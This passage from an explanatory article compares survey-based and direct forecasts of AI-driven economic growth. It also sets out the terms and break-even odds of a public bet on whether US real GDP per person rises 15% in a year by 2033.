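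Growth forecasts also seem to be much higher when they are calculated from people's expectations about AI than when people forecast growth directly. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how often people would use it and how much time it would save. They then ran each person's answers through the model, which gave median growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked a sample of the public to forecast growth directly, the answer was 2.4% for 2025–2029.

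The two surveys cover different periods and took place months apart, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the gap suggests either that people don't apply their beliefs about AI to the economy, or that they expect obstacles the model leaves out, such as business slumps, weak demand and political responses. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data, and more than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up research.

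### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Moll agreed to bet that AI wouldn't bring explosive growth soon. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on it. Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them, staking $40,000 and $200,000 respectively.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody has to set money aside before the bet is settled.

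For each dollar that the fast-growth side risks, it can win four. If *p* is the probability of a 15% year, it breaks even when

4*p* = 1 – *p*,

which gives *p* = 20%. That number is the dividing line between the two sides, and need not be anyone's actual forecast. MacAskill could think the chance is 25% or 60%, and Moll could think it is 15% or close to zero.

A cautious bettor on the fast-growth side would want better odds, because she wins only in a world where money matters less to her. If people in that world were twice as rich as otherwise, and γ were 1, each dollar she won would be worth half as much to her, and she would take the bet only if she thought her chance of winning was at least 33%. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because any winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

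Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but regards the disagreement as genuine on both sides. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which Barnett wins if world output or energy use rises 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. That bet runs nine years longer than Moll's.

Bets by five people are weak evidence about the likelihood of a boom, and the threshold is so high that Moll could win during one. Growth of 10% a year from 2027 to 2033 would almost double income per person, and he would still win. He would also win easily in Anthropic's substantial scenario, where growth reaches 5.4%, but would probably lose in its extreme scenario if that happened by 2033.

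A low chance of 15% growth is therefore compatible with a high chance of 5%. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that the geniuses arrive by 2030. If they do, she sees an 80% chance that growth reaches 5% in at least one year by 2033, but only a 10% chance that it reaches 15%. She therefore gives 5% growth a 40% chance and 15% growth a 5% chance. She should take Moll's side of the bet, even though she expects AI to matter a great deal. Moll is in a similar position, since his and Imas's baseline is 4–5% growth.
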